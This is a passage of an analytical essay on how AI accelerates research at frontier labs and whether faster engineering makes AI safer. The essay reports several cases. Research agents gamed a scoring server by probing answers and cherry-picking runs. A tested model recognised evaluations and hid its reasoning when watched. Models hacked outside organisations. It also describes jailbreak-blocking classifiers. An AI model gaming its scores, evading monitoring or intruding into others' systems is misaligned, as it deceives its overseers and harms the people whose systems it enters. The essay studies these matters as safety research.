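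Anthropic made a more modest claim about its research as a whole. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it said that AI had made this research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also acknowledged there that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

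The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic treats two years of progress in one as an early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development before the models reach that threshold. The evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

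Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this figure in September to help show the public how quickly AI is taking over AI development. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and either led or collaborated closely with people on over 90%. It wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

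The 26% is a share of the work, so the speedup depends on how much of people's time it saves. If it saved 26% of their time, research would be about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the rest.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | April–June 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
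| Code contributed per engineer | July–September 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | Median of 4 times |
| Work that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic's public estimate of research speed | August 2026 | Less than 2 times |

The measured gains get smaller as the measures get closer to actual research progress. Amdahl's law predicts this because each step closer includes more work that AI hasn't sped up as much. Deciding what to do next is one example of such work. Claude models did well at this when Anthropic picked moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. But on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, a judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

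### Feeling faster

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

If Anthropic's staff overestimated their output by the same proportion, the median of four times would fall to a little under three. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error, because the tools are much better now and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them. The trial is better evidence that the error can be large, and that people can think the tools sped them up when they were actually slowed down.

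METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but couldn't get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which makes the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

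That last problem would be far worse at a frontier company. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents, or nearly six per employee, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An engineer who checks on six agents in turn can't easily say how many hours each job took, let alone how long it would have taken without the agents.

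Without a good trial, researchers have relied on surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. After looking at some of the respondents' public work, METR suspected that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

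That survey was about value, while Anthropic's poll was about output. Someone who writes four reports instead of one has quadrupled their output, but the extra three may not have been worth writing. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

### METR's estimate

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal test scores, including those of models Anthropic hadn't released. It looked at how quickly the models were improving instead of asking people how fast they felt they were working.

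METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

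METR's estimate is closer to Anthropic's than the headlines suggested. If research is going twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless thought the Risk Report understated the overall acceleration.

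The same investigation gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

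The factor of two is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

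METR's breakdown also suggests that hiring explains only a small part of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then the new staff, better data, new research ideas and everything else together caused only 20%. The new staff may well have contributed more than this implies, because research often gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and a growing staff may have been needed just to keep up the old pace. But there is no sign that adding thousands of people, in all kinds of jobs, made research dramatically faster.

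These figures allow a very rough estimate of one engineer's effect. Suppose eight times as much engineering doubled the speed of research. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so each doubling of engineering made research about 26% faster, which means 1% more engineering gives about a third of a percent more research. One extra engineer at a company with 1,000 of them would therefore bring a year's research forward by about three hours. If much of the extra code was padding and engineering only tripled, the gain would be five or six hours.

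This is an average, calculated as if engineering caused the whole speedup. The tools engineers in the earlier example each gained the company more than two days because their work saved time for 200 other people. An engineer is more likely to have such a large effect by joining a tools team than by writing more of the code that Claude already writes quickly, but most tools won't save every researcher an hour a week.

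### Waiting for chips

A researcher who works faster may spend longer waiting for experiments to run. If an experiment takes a day to write and three days to run, writing the code instantly cuts the total from four days to three. Extra engineers can shorten the run only by making the experiment more efficient or getting more chips for it.

In a simple model, people's work and compute have equal weight, and research speed grows with the square root of each. If compute stays the same and staff get four times as much done, research goes twice as fast. The median answer in the March poll could then be roughly right and still fit METR's estimate. If staff were 12 times as productive, research should go about 3.5 times as fast, which is faster than METR thinks likely. The equal weights are only an assumption, and economists disagree about how well one input can substitute for the other.

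*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute between research staff and compute. It uses data on both from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from 2014 to 2024. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is well above one, a company can make up for scarce compute by hiring more people. If it is close to zero, more of one input adds little without more of the other.

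Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first counted all research compute equally and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning people could replace compute fairly easily. The second accounted for the enormous growth in the size of the best models, which meant a given number of chips could run far fewer experiments near that size. It gave an elasticity of about zero, meaning people could hardly replace compute at all.

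The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a technique that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, clever staff can get by with little compute, but if it often fails at full size, they have to wait for the big experiments. For example, the Claude agents' safety result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle the question because they had data on only four companies, much of it estimated.

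Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) approached the same question with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine an ordinary company with 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and a year to work. A second company, SlowCorp, has only 800 staff and one week, but 500 million chips, which gives it about the same total compute. Most people would expect SlowCorp to make far less progress, because its staff would hardly have time to look at one set of results before choosing the next experiments.

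Greenblatt and Lifland argue that if taking away so much labour would slow research down a lot, then adding a lot should speed it up. Their third company has the same total compute as the others, but it has 200,000 automated researchers, all as good as the best in the world, who think 50 times as fast as people. Anyone who expects compute to hold this company back almost completely should explain why labour matters so much more in the first comparison than in the second.

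One possible explanation is diminishing returns. A restaurant with one stove can barely serve dinner if it loses most of its cooks, but doubling the number of cooks won't double the number of meals. Today's AI companies may similarly be staffed at a level where losing people would hurt much more than adding people would help. The thought experiment gives reason to doubt that limited compute makes extra people useless, but because it involves enormous changes in labour, it can't show how much the next engineer adds.

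METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. That counts somewhat against the view that compute strictly limits progress. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and wasn't confident in its conclusion.

If compute limits research speed, infrastructure engineers become more valuable because they can get more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An engineer who made a tenth of that run 1% more efficiently would save about $10 million every quarter, many times their salary. This is probably the best argument that a single engineer can have an unusually large effect on research speed.

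Claude is getting good at this work too. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so similar gains are unlikely in a real training run, where engineers have already made the obvious changes. The test also leaves out hardware failures and competing needs among teams, which engineers have to deal with on real clusters.

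### The next candidate

These estimates compare hiring an engineer with leaving the job empty. But if the next candidate would do 90% as much, the engineer adds only a tenth of the job's total effect on research speed. For the successful tools engineer above, that reduces two days a year to about five or six hours.

The difference between two engineers who both passed the interviews may be small. Anthropic's study of Claude Code users found only a modest difference in success between intermediate and expert users. But the difference is likely to be larger on long, vague projects, where one engineer may build a tool that everybody adopts and another may spend six months on something nobody needs.

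It also takes time to find another candidate. If the job stayed empty for three months and then went to someone 90% as good, taking it would add about a third of an engineer's work in the first year, rather than a tenth. If the company hires everyone who meets its standard, nobody replaces a candidate who declines, and the company has one engineer fewer. Anthropic has grown so fast that many of its jobs could be closer to this last case than to one where candidates compete for a single place.

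The candidate who misses out on the job might join OpenAI and speed up its research instead, or take a safety job they would otherwise have turned down. A complete calculation would have to follow this chain from employer to employer, and nobody has the data. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision.

The anonymous adviser who estimated a new capabilities researcher's contribution at one part in 6,000 based the argument on one person being a small part of a large field, not on whether someone else would have filled the job. One part in 6,000 of a year's progress is about an hour and a half. That is close to the three hours estimated above for an average engineer, although that estimate is for a single company's research, and speeding up one company doesn't speed up the whole field by the same amount. The tools engineer's two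 days are nearly 40 times the adviser's figure, so that figure may be about right for a typical engineer but much too low for one whose work everyone uses.

If faster AI development puts a very large number of people at risk, one person's 6,000th share of that risk could still outweigh everything else they do in their career. The adviser's answer was a belief that bringing AI forward slightly today harms safety little compared with the benefit of having more people who are worried about AI in good positions later. Someone who rejects that belief shouldn't be very reassured by the small fraction. The adviser also said that this argument didn't apply to major labs or funders, whose choices are large enough to matter.

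80,000 Hours doesn't entirely dismiss this kind of reasoning, since almost any job causes some harm and it thinks a rule against ever doing so would be too extreme. But it says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you believe is harmful overall, even if somebody else would do it just as well.

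## Whether faster research makes AI safer

Engineers who speed up research at a frontier AI company make AI safer only if safety researchers also work faster, their extra work leads to protections that companies can use, and those protections do more good than faster capabilities work does harm. Public evidence is strongest on the protections, and there is little on whose work gets faster. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends heavily on how much good you expect the company to do with its success.

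### Who gets the speed

METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic concerns the models' capabilities, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. There seems to be no equivalent estimate for safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. McCandlish said the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That worry is reasonable for training methods, but publishing how much faster the safety teams work would help competitors very little.

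Safety research may well gain less from AI agents than capabilities research does. Agents are most useful where a computer can score the result, and capabilities researchers have plenty of scores, such as pretraining loss and coding benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is hiding its goals has no known correct answer to check results against. On the other hand, some safety teams have so few engineers that agents may let them do work they would otherwise have to skip.

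Executives can change the split between safety and capabilities research faster than any tool can. Mathur reports that Anthropic is now moving 100 or more people to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. The company also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This favours safety researchers, who can use the model immediately. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every eight weeks, capabilities researchers would lack the best one for a quarter of the time.

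In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer.

### Automated safety research

The best public example of faster safety research is the April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents did far better than two Anthropic researchers on the problem of how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. Researchers study this problem by using a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model judges which of two chatbot answers is better, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those judgments. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as if all the judgments had been right.

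The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct marks − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct marks. A method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. On this scale, the researchers' best result of 23% would mean 64.6% accuracy, and the agents' 97% would mean 79.4%.

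In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models so small that each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents weren't obviously cheaper than the two researchers. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, a week of their combined time would cost about $19,000. The comparison was also slightly unequal, because the researchers tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, Anthropic could start a thousand more agents tomorrow but couldn't hire that many more alignment researchers.

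The project needed a lot of engineering. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum, and saved its code in shared storage. A separate server scored the agents' answers. The team kept important logs outside the sandboxes so that agents couldn't delete them by accident.

When the team gave each agent a different research direction, the agents improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without assigned directions, they crowded into a few popular ideas. In less formal tests, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and better when they each had a local copy of everyone's findings than when they had to search a database. An experienced infrastructure engineer could have made all of these improvements without knowing much about alignment.

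The scoring server caused the most trouble. An agent could change one answer, submit again and see whether its score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Some agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a set of coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

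The researchers therefore tested the agents' methods on new kinds of data. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, which was still twice the best human result. Another worked in mathematics but failed in coding.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, which was not the agents' best result. Wen and colleagues suspect it failed because they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models, but the experiment hasn't yet produced a protection anyone can use.

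Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat. An engineer who builds such evaluations for safety problems mainly helps safety. One who builds a platform for running teams of agents will probably help capabilities researchers at least as much as safety researchers, because the platform will work on any problem with a score. Anthropic has published its code and data for this experiment, so researchers elsewhere can use them.

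### The falling cost of a safeguard

Engineering has a clearer record in safeguards, which companies are more likely to keep using if they are cheaper. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check conversations with Claude for dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules, which might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests.

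*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this protection added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the old design with three newer ones.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real requests refused |
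|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate checks on each side of the conversation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of the conversation together made the classifier harder to fool but raised its running cost by half. The team then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. Much of the saving came from more routine engineering. Using a newer model for the expensive classifier and improving the software that ran it cut costs threefold, before counting any saving from the cheaper classifier.

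The last design replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that adds almost no cost because it reads activations Claude has already computed while writing its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and that the whole system added roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. On the $1 billion bill, that would be about $10 million. This design was the cheapest and, in testing, the hardest to get round.

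Anthropic says refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of this drop probably didn't come from the new design, because the old one refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues set it up again for their comparison. The fall in the amount of computing needed is much more impressive. The paper credits 15 of its 29 authors for infrastructure or monitoring, so engineers seem to have done much of the work.

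OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute, which looks for dangerous topics, followed by one that takes more. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable series of figures for the compute its checks use.

A good result for one model may not last, because a stronger model can make the problem hard again. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which sends questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set these safeguards cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they applied in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some of those sessions were harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. These sessions aren't directly comparable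 with the refusals in the table.

Another recent safeguard gets better as Claude does. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. The system reuses stored computations, so each assessment takes little extra computation. With Fable 5, it caught 94% of the high-priority conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier may also miss some misuse, so the 94% isn't the share of all serious misuse caught. Since June, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

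Safeguards like these also help a company release its models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the two models returned after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The engineers who built the classifier made the model safer to use and probably also got the model back to customers sooner.

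### From findings to working protections

Some useful protections are ordinary engineering. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Several of the break-ins happened during tests. Meta's model had internet access because of a configuration mistake, which a careful engineer can fix. Anthropic discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, a review that was possible only because the company had kept the records.

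Security has also benefited from faster work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Claude is helping it write replacements for outside software that it no longer wants to depend on. The number doesn't measure how serious the problems were. But fixing a flaw that a thief could use protects the system right away, without the years of further research that a promising alignment method may need.

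Other protections fail because nobody knows how to build them well enough. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks this year after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

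More tests of the same kind, which faster tools might have allowed, wouldn't have helped much if the model recognised them. The testers needed a better method, and OpenAI's executives needed to be willing to wait for one. They do sometimes stop a release, as in September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised.

### A break-even calculation

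Even if faster safety research does produce good protections, a shared tool could still do harm by speeding up capabilities research more. Suppose a tool lets a company run some extra experiments. A share *s* of them are safety experiments, each of which does an amount of good *b*. The rest are capabilities experiments, each of which does an amount of harm *h*. The tool helps on balance if

*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *h*, or equivalently *b*/*h* > (1 − *s*)/*s*.

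| Share of the benefit going to safety | Good per safety experiment needed to offset the harm per capabilities experiment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 20% | 4 times |
| 50% | Equal |
| 80% | One quarter |

The earlier figure of about 16 times, for a 6% share, came from the same formula. Raising the share from 5% to 10% cuts the ratio by more than half, while raising it from 50% to 55% cuts it by less than a fifth.

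The formula is too simple because it treats every experiment as either purely good or purely harmful. RLHF had both good and harmful effects, and self-assessment improves when capabilities researchers make Claude smarter. The formula also treats all experiments as equal in size, although a safety team might learn more from reading a hundred transcripts than from an expensive training run.

Being replaceable reduces the good and the harm an engineer does by the same proportion, so it doesn't change whether their work is beneficial overall. An engineer who thinks a tool is harmful can take some comfort from being replaceable, but that doesn't make working on the tool beneficial.

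The most important assumption is that an extra safety experiment is worth the same however many others there are. An extra experiment usually adds less when there are more of them, because the easiest discoveries come first. Suppose a company runs five safety experiments and 95 capabilities experiments a week, and a new tool lets everyone run 10% more. That adds half a safety experiment and 9.5 capabilities experiments, so under the assumption, a safety experiment would have to matter 19 times as much as a capabilities experiment for the additions to balance. But if each doubling of research produces about the same amount of progress, an extra experiment produces 19 times as much progress for the group running five as for the group running 95.

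The two nineteens then cancel out, so the tool helps if 10% more safety research does more good than 10% more capabilities research does harm, whatever the two groups' sizes. This test is much easier to pass, and may be too easy. Safety researchers at the company also build on work done elsewhere, so the field is larger than those five experiments suggest, and progress in a small field isn't always easy. The true ratio at a 5% share is probably below 19, but nobody has the data to say how far below.

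### What a careful company changes

The calculation so far treats capabilities work as harmful wherever it happens. Someone who trusts Anthropic would say that its capabilities work also gives a careful company more influence over competitors, customers and the law. On that view, the net harm of each experiment is *h* minus the good this influence does.

If 5% of a tool's benefit goes to safety and the company's influence offsets half the harm of its capabilities work, the ratio needed falls from 19 to 9.5. If it offsets nine-tenths, the ratio is 1.9. If it offsets all of the harm or more, the company's capabilities work is no longer harmful on balance, and the tool could be worth building even if no safety researcher used it. People who agree about what a tools team does can therefore still disagree about whether to join it, because they judge the company's influence differently.

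Competitors' reactions could also make the harm larger. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise other companies' standards but also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as improve their safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. If competitors' reactions increased the harm by half, and Anthropic's influence on them brought no offsetting benefit, the ratio would rise from 19 to 28.5.

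No experiment can settle how much harm a careful company's influence offsets, and a slightly better model may add little to that influence. For an engineer who is unsure about this, the share of the tool's use that goes to safety matters a great deal. If 80% of the experiments run with the tool are safety experiments, it is worth building even if each capabilities experiment does almost four times as much harm as each safety experiment does good.

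### What delay buys

Companies can also give safety researchers more time by slowing capabilities work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that protections could keep up. Amodei wanted them to use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and "operational excellence", according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Operational excellence includes better monitoring, sandboxes and training environments, so much of it is engineering work.

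Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. Amodei called it substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he said Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these medians:

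| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

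The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. A waiting period slows the research itself, because researchers have to work with an older model each time. The effect builds up over several generations if the company keeps to the rule for all of them. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All of the figures are very uncertain.

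The 2–3 days also measure only one benefit of the delay. Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its security and training data before the new model exists. If 100 people spent those six weeks entirely on safety, they would do about 12 person-years of work. That could be valuable even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrived.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. It also notes that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But its length depends on a schedule that only Anthropic knows.

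In the earlier example, a tools engineer who helped save 200 researchers an hour a week sped up their research by about two days a year, nearly as much as the six-week delay is estimated to gain. The comparison is loose, because the example assumed a company with only 200 researchers and a very successful tool, and speeding up one company's research doesn't necessarily bring dangerous capabilities forward by the same amount. Even so, a few excellent tools engineers might plausibly undo much of what a well-publicised delay achieves, unless their tools mostly help safety researchers.

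Faster research also gives people outside the company less time to prepare. Suppose a company expects to build a dangerous model in 24 months and to finish 100 safety projects first. If a tool made all its research twice as fast, the company would still finish the 100 projects first, but the model would arrive in 12 months. A legislature that needed 18 months to pass a law would be too late, and so might independent evaluators who were still hiring. Software maintainers already have too little time to deal with the vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found.

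How much this matters depends on how long good preparation takes. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing does more good than harm, partly because governments may regulate badly. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small without stopping development, if they make the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Someone who agrees with Lifland should worry about a job that brings dangerous models forward by even a few days, because in his view there is already far too little time to prepare. On Amodei's view, a few days' difference is less of a worry than whether the company uses its time well.

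## Whether engineers change what their companies do

Engineers can also reduce risk by changing their company's decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks this shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good there anyway. It thinks employees have the best chance of becoming part of a company's "conscience" while the company is small. It also warns that complaints and resignations often make no difference and can backfire.

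| Route | What an ordinary engineer can do | What seniority adds |
|---|---|---|
| Making a safety measure cheap | Build it, or cut its cost | A say in which measures get funding |
| Raising objections | Report a specific problem | A hearing from executives |
| Collective letters | Sign, sometimes anonymously | Attention from executives and the press |
| Refusing work | Ask for a different project | More bargaining power |
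| Resigning | Leave, with or without a public statement | Press coverage, and a gap that is harder to fill |
| Reporting to authorities | Tell a regulator about a danger | Little, though legal protection can depend on the job |

Engineers can make a safety measure cheap without campaigning for it. An executive might reject a safeguard that adds 25% to the cost of running a model but accept one that adds 1%, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Shlegeris expects worried staff at a careless company to rely mostly on such cheap measures.

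An engineer's objection probably carries most weight when it concerns something the engineer knows better than anyone else, such as a test that gives wrong results. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ordinary engineers don't have that advantage when they object to a contract or a political donation. Being able to refuse work depends mostly on having an understanding manager, and staff at Google DeepMind are still asking for a formal right to refuse.

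### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". More than 730 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within five days, according to Allwork.Space's *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back at the Helm of OpenAI* (2023). Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* reports that about 95% of employees signed the petition.

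This is the clearest example of how much power the staff of a frontier company can have. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had announced a new team for Altman to lead, and AI talent was in high demand, as Fortune (2023) noted. But investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Nobody can say how much each pressure contributed to his return.

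The employees' campaign to reinstate Sam Altman wasn't meant to make OpenAI safer, and may have made it less safe. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, both with close ties to AI safety, lost their seats.

Staff who wanted more safety work had much less success the following spring. The leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Even they hadn't been able to get the team the fifth of OpenAI's compute it was promised, and the company dissolved the team after they left. Later that month, OpenAI set up a board safety committee that included Altman. The resignations may have prompted this, although OpenAI had also just begun training its next frontier model.

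OpenAI had promised the compute over four years, so it could always say that the rest would come later. Compute was also the company's scarcest resource, and no outside body could enforce the promise.

A different protest succeeded that month. OpenAI had been threatening to take away departing employees' equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, refused to sign, though he expected to lose a fortune in shares. After journalists reported on the agreements, a public outcry led OpenAI to drop them.

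Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the practice, but press coverage and the risk of legal trouble probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI could also drop the agreements without giving up compute or delaying a product, which may explain the result better than the strength of the protest does.

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI announced the next month that the nonprofit would keep control. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had been negotiating with the company and could have tried to block the plan in court, so they probably influenced the decision more than the former employees did.

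### The military contracts of 2026

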